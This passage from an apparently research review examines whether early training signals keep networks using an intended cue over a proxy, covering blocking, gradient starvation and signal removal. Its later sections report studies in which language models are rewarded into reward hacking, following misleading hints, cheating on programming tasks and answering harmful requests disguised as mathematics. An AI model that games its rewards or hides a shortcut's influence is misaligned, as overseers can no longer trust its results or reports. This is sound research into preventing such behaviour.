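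The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It was fitted to all 298 agents in the study, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, and had an average prediction error of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that used only the last stage had an error of 0.204, so earlier training matters. But a version that left out the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. Order mattered mainly when the two goals shared a feature.

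The model suggests that a signal applied before the main training might still favor the intended cue after designers remove it, although the maze study did not test this inference. If a signal has given the coin a value of 0.8 before the agent begins training in the original CoinRun levels, only 0.2 remains to be learned. The two cues split this equally, so the coin ends up at 0.9 and the right-hand end at 0.1. Without the signal, each would be at 0.5. If the signal came afterwards and rewarded only the coin, it could raise the coin to 1, but the right-hand end would stay at 0.5.

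This protection should last only while the later reward does not distinguish between the cues. In mazes with an unrewarded object, the model's equations also lower the value of that object's features. A later reward that favours the proxy over the intended cue would therefore gradually remove the protection.

The maze agents all used the same network design and algorithm, with one random seed each, and their training had at most two stages. Each stage used an ordinary reward for reaching a goal, so these experiments did not test an auxiliary signal.

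### Gradient starvation

Blocking has a counterpart within a single stage of training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one. The paper describes a class in which every example has one feature and only 10% also have a second. Neither feature appears outside the class, so the second alone is enough to identify it. Yet a network trained on these examples gives the class a probability of at most 72% when only the second feature is present.

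The cause is the usual classification loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. An example's effect on the network's output is proportional to 1 − p. If a proxy has already raised p from 0.5 to 0.99, 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and the intended cue gets one fiftieth of the gradient it would otherwise get. Under GRPO, the intended cue can get no gradient at all if the proxy makes every answer in a group correct.

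*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that the effect occurs in a simplified setting with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. In an experiment with points on a plane, moving the two classes slightly apart made a network ignore the vertical axis. Neither longer training nor several standard forms of regularization helped.

The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the network's raw outputs ŷ:

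total loss = classification loss + (λ/2) Σ ŷ²

The penalty stops the network from becoming extremely confident, so examples that the proxy already classifies correctly continue to affect training. In the simplified setting, this lets the network learn the features independently. The penalty makes the network more likely to learn a slower cue, but it doesn't remove the faster one. Designers can use it without knowing the proxy, though it doesn't identify which cue they intended.

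### A head start that one epoch erased

If early learning matters, designers might protect a network by making the proxy unreliable at the start. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* tested this with photographs of ten classes of object, each overlaid with a texture. During early training, the texture matched the object's class with a set probability (chance was 10%). The networks were then fine-tuned on images in which the texture was a highly reliable guide to the class.

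The table shows how the networks classified images whose object and texture pointed to different classes, averaged over two network designs and three seeds.

| Early texture match | By object, before fine-tuning | By texture, before | By object, after 1 epoch | By texture, after 1 epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
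| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

One epoch of fine-tuning erased most of the benefit, and after 48 epochs every network classified entirely by texture. Reducing image quality early in training did not help. When the texture still matched the class every time, networks trained on degraded images classified by texture 98.1% of the time even before fine-tuning.

The benefit lasted better on handwritten digits. After one epoch of fine-tuning, a small convolutional network that had started with a 25% texture match still classified 63.3% of conflicting images by digit, compared with 3.2% for one that had started with a perfect match. For a small attention-based network, the figures were 95.4% and 48.0%.

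Blocking could explain the difference. Even the best group of networks recognized the object in only 30.5% of conflicting photographs before fine-tuning, which left many errors that using the texture could correct. Digit shapes are easier to learn, so fewer such errors may have remained. This is also an inference, but it suggests that an early signal should stay on until the policy can use the intended cue well, not just until it ignores the proxy.

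### Switching a signal off

The most direct removal test comes from image classification. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained networks for 200 epochs and switched two common aids, weight decay and data augmentation, on or off at different times. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, and data augmentation adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the training images.

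Removing weight decay or data augmentation after about 100 epochs had no measurable effect on final accuracy. The parameters kept changing after weight decay ended, so the networks had not simply got stuck. Starting weight decay only at epoch 50 gave a final error of about 7%, compared with 5% when it was on throughout training, and starting it even later gave no benefit. The timing of data augmentation mattered less.

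These results show that a temporary loss term can have a lasting effect. In Byrd and Lipton's reweighting experiments, by contrast, the effect of most weightings faded during long training even though the weights remained in place. However, Golatkar and colleagues measured only accuracy on ordinary test images, and nothing in the later training worked against the early benefit.

Reinforcement learning researchers also phase out auxiliary signals, usually to speed up learning. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025), the policy's loss at first came entirely from a teacher's recommended actions. One version reduced the teacher's influence by 25% at each training interval, and another removed it after three intervals. Both matched the teacher's performance by about episode 20, while ordinary PPO took until about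 episode 110. The experiment measured only performance, not which cues the agents used.

A schedule based on performance could remove a signal at the wrong time. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) proposes switching auxiliary rewards on and off, one at a time, according to the policy's score on a separate set of development questions. Those questions would have to include conflict cases for the schedule to protect the intended cue.

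*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) first trains robots on a basic task reward, then adds further reward terms either suddenly or gradually. The paper argues that a sudden change may be safe because the basic reward is part of the full one, so their gradients partly agree. But the maze model suggests that this order is risky for protecting a cue, because the policy may come to rely on a proxy before the other terms begin.

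The best time to introduce safety data during pretraining can depend on how the model will generate text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced refusals and rewritten versions of harmful texts at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%, using only safe text until then. With ordinary text generation, the two later starts produced the safest models immediately after pretraining. Starting at the beginning was best when the models used a search that drops continuations likely to be harmful. Models that started later also saw fewer safety examples in total, so the comparison varies both the amount and the timing of the signal.

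None of these studies trains a policy to use an intended cue, removes the auxiliary signal, continues training with a reward that fits both cues equally well, and then runs a conflict test. That experiment would directly test the inference from the maze model.

### When later training rewards the proxy

The evidence is much clearer when later training opposes the signal. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first used BCT, Chua and colleagues' consistency method, to make Llama 3.1 8B ignore hints for wrong answers. For types of hint not used in this training, the rate at which hints changed the model's answer fell from 10% to 2.5%. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on prompts, 90% of which hinted at a wrong answer, and rewarded it for choosing that answer. The rate rose above 99%, the same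 as for a model that had never received BCT.

The effect of another kind of early training lasted through reinforcement learning. Turpin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on reasoning that stated when a hint had influenced the answer. After reinforcement learning, this copy also followed the hints more than 99% of the time, but its reasoning stated their influence in 94% of those cases, up from 43% before. The rate was 11% for the model without early training and 1% for the model trained with BCT.

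Ignoring the hint reduced the reward but admitting its influence did not, so reinforcement learning did not discourage the admission. A signal is therefore more likely to survive later training if the behaviour it teaches is compatible with earning the reward, although in this case the signal only made the shortcut easier to detect.

Early prevention can also last if the model never discovers the shortcut. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, removing the cheating examples from the data before reinforcement learning kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating near zero throughout the run, although cheating would still have earned full reward. The model's real success rate reached about 78%. This method requires identifying the cheating examples only once, whereas a penalty requires detecting cheats throughout training.

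Keeping a signal on during later training may not be enough if it acts in different situations from the reward that opposes it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of written rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. This table shows how often it gave a seriously harmful answer to new requests of this kind:

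| Training | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the rules | 82% | About the same as the model below |
| Trained on the rules first | 60% | About the same as the model above |
| Also rewarded for following the rules on some other prompts | Lower than without this reward | 65% |

Training on the rules slowed the change but did not prevent it. A model trained on every rule except the one against harm was slowed about as much, so the delay did not come specifically from that rule. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. About a quarter of each training step consisted of questions where models were rewarded for following the rules, including some about not gaming a metric, but this did not reduce cheating on new programming tasks. The questions were single exchanges, while the programming tasks took many steps, so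 rewarding rule-following on tasks like those might have worked better.

Some effects of the early training persisted outside the behaviour that the later reward encouraged. After the same programming training, the models first trained on the rules cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing and other text tasks with an exploitable grading rule. Khursheed and colleagues suggest this could explain why the effects of similar training persisted in earlier studies when the later reward did not favour the opposite behaviour.

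But an early effect can fade even when later training does not oppose it. The rules also told the model to favour American companies, and later training often weakened this preference even when its reward had nothing to do with companies. After consistency training, fine-tuning on harmless examples likewise made models follow hints more often, and long training on geometry reduced a small model's ability to find points in an image.
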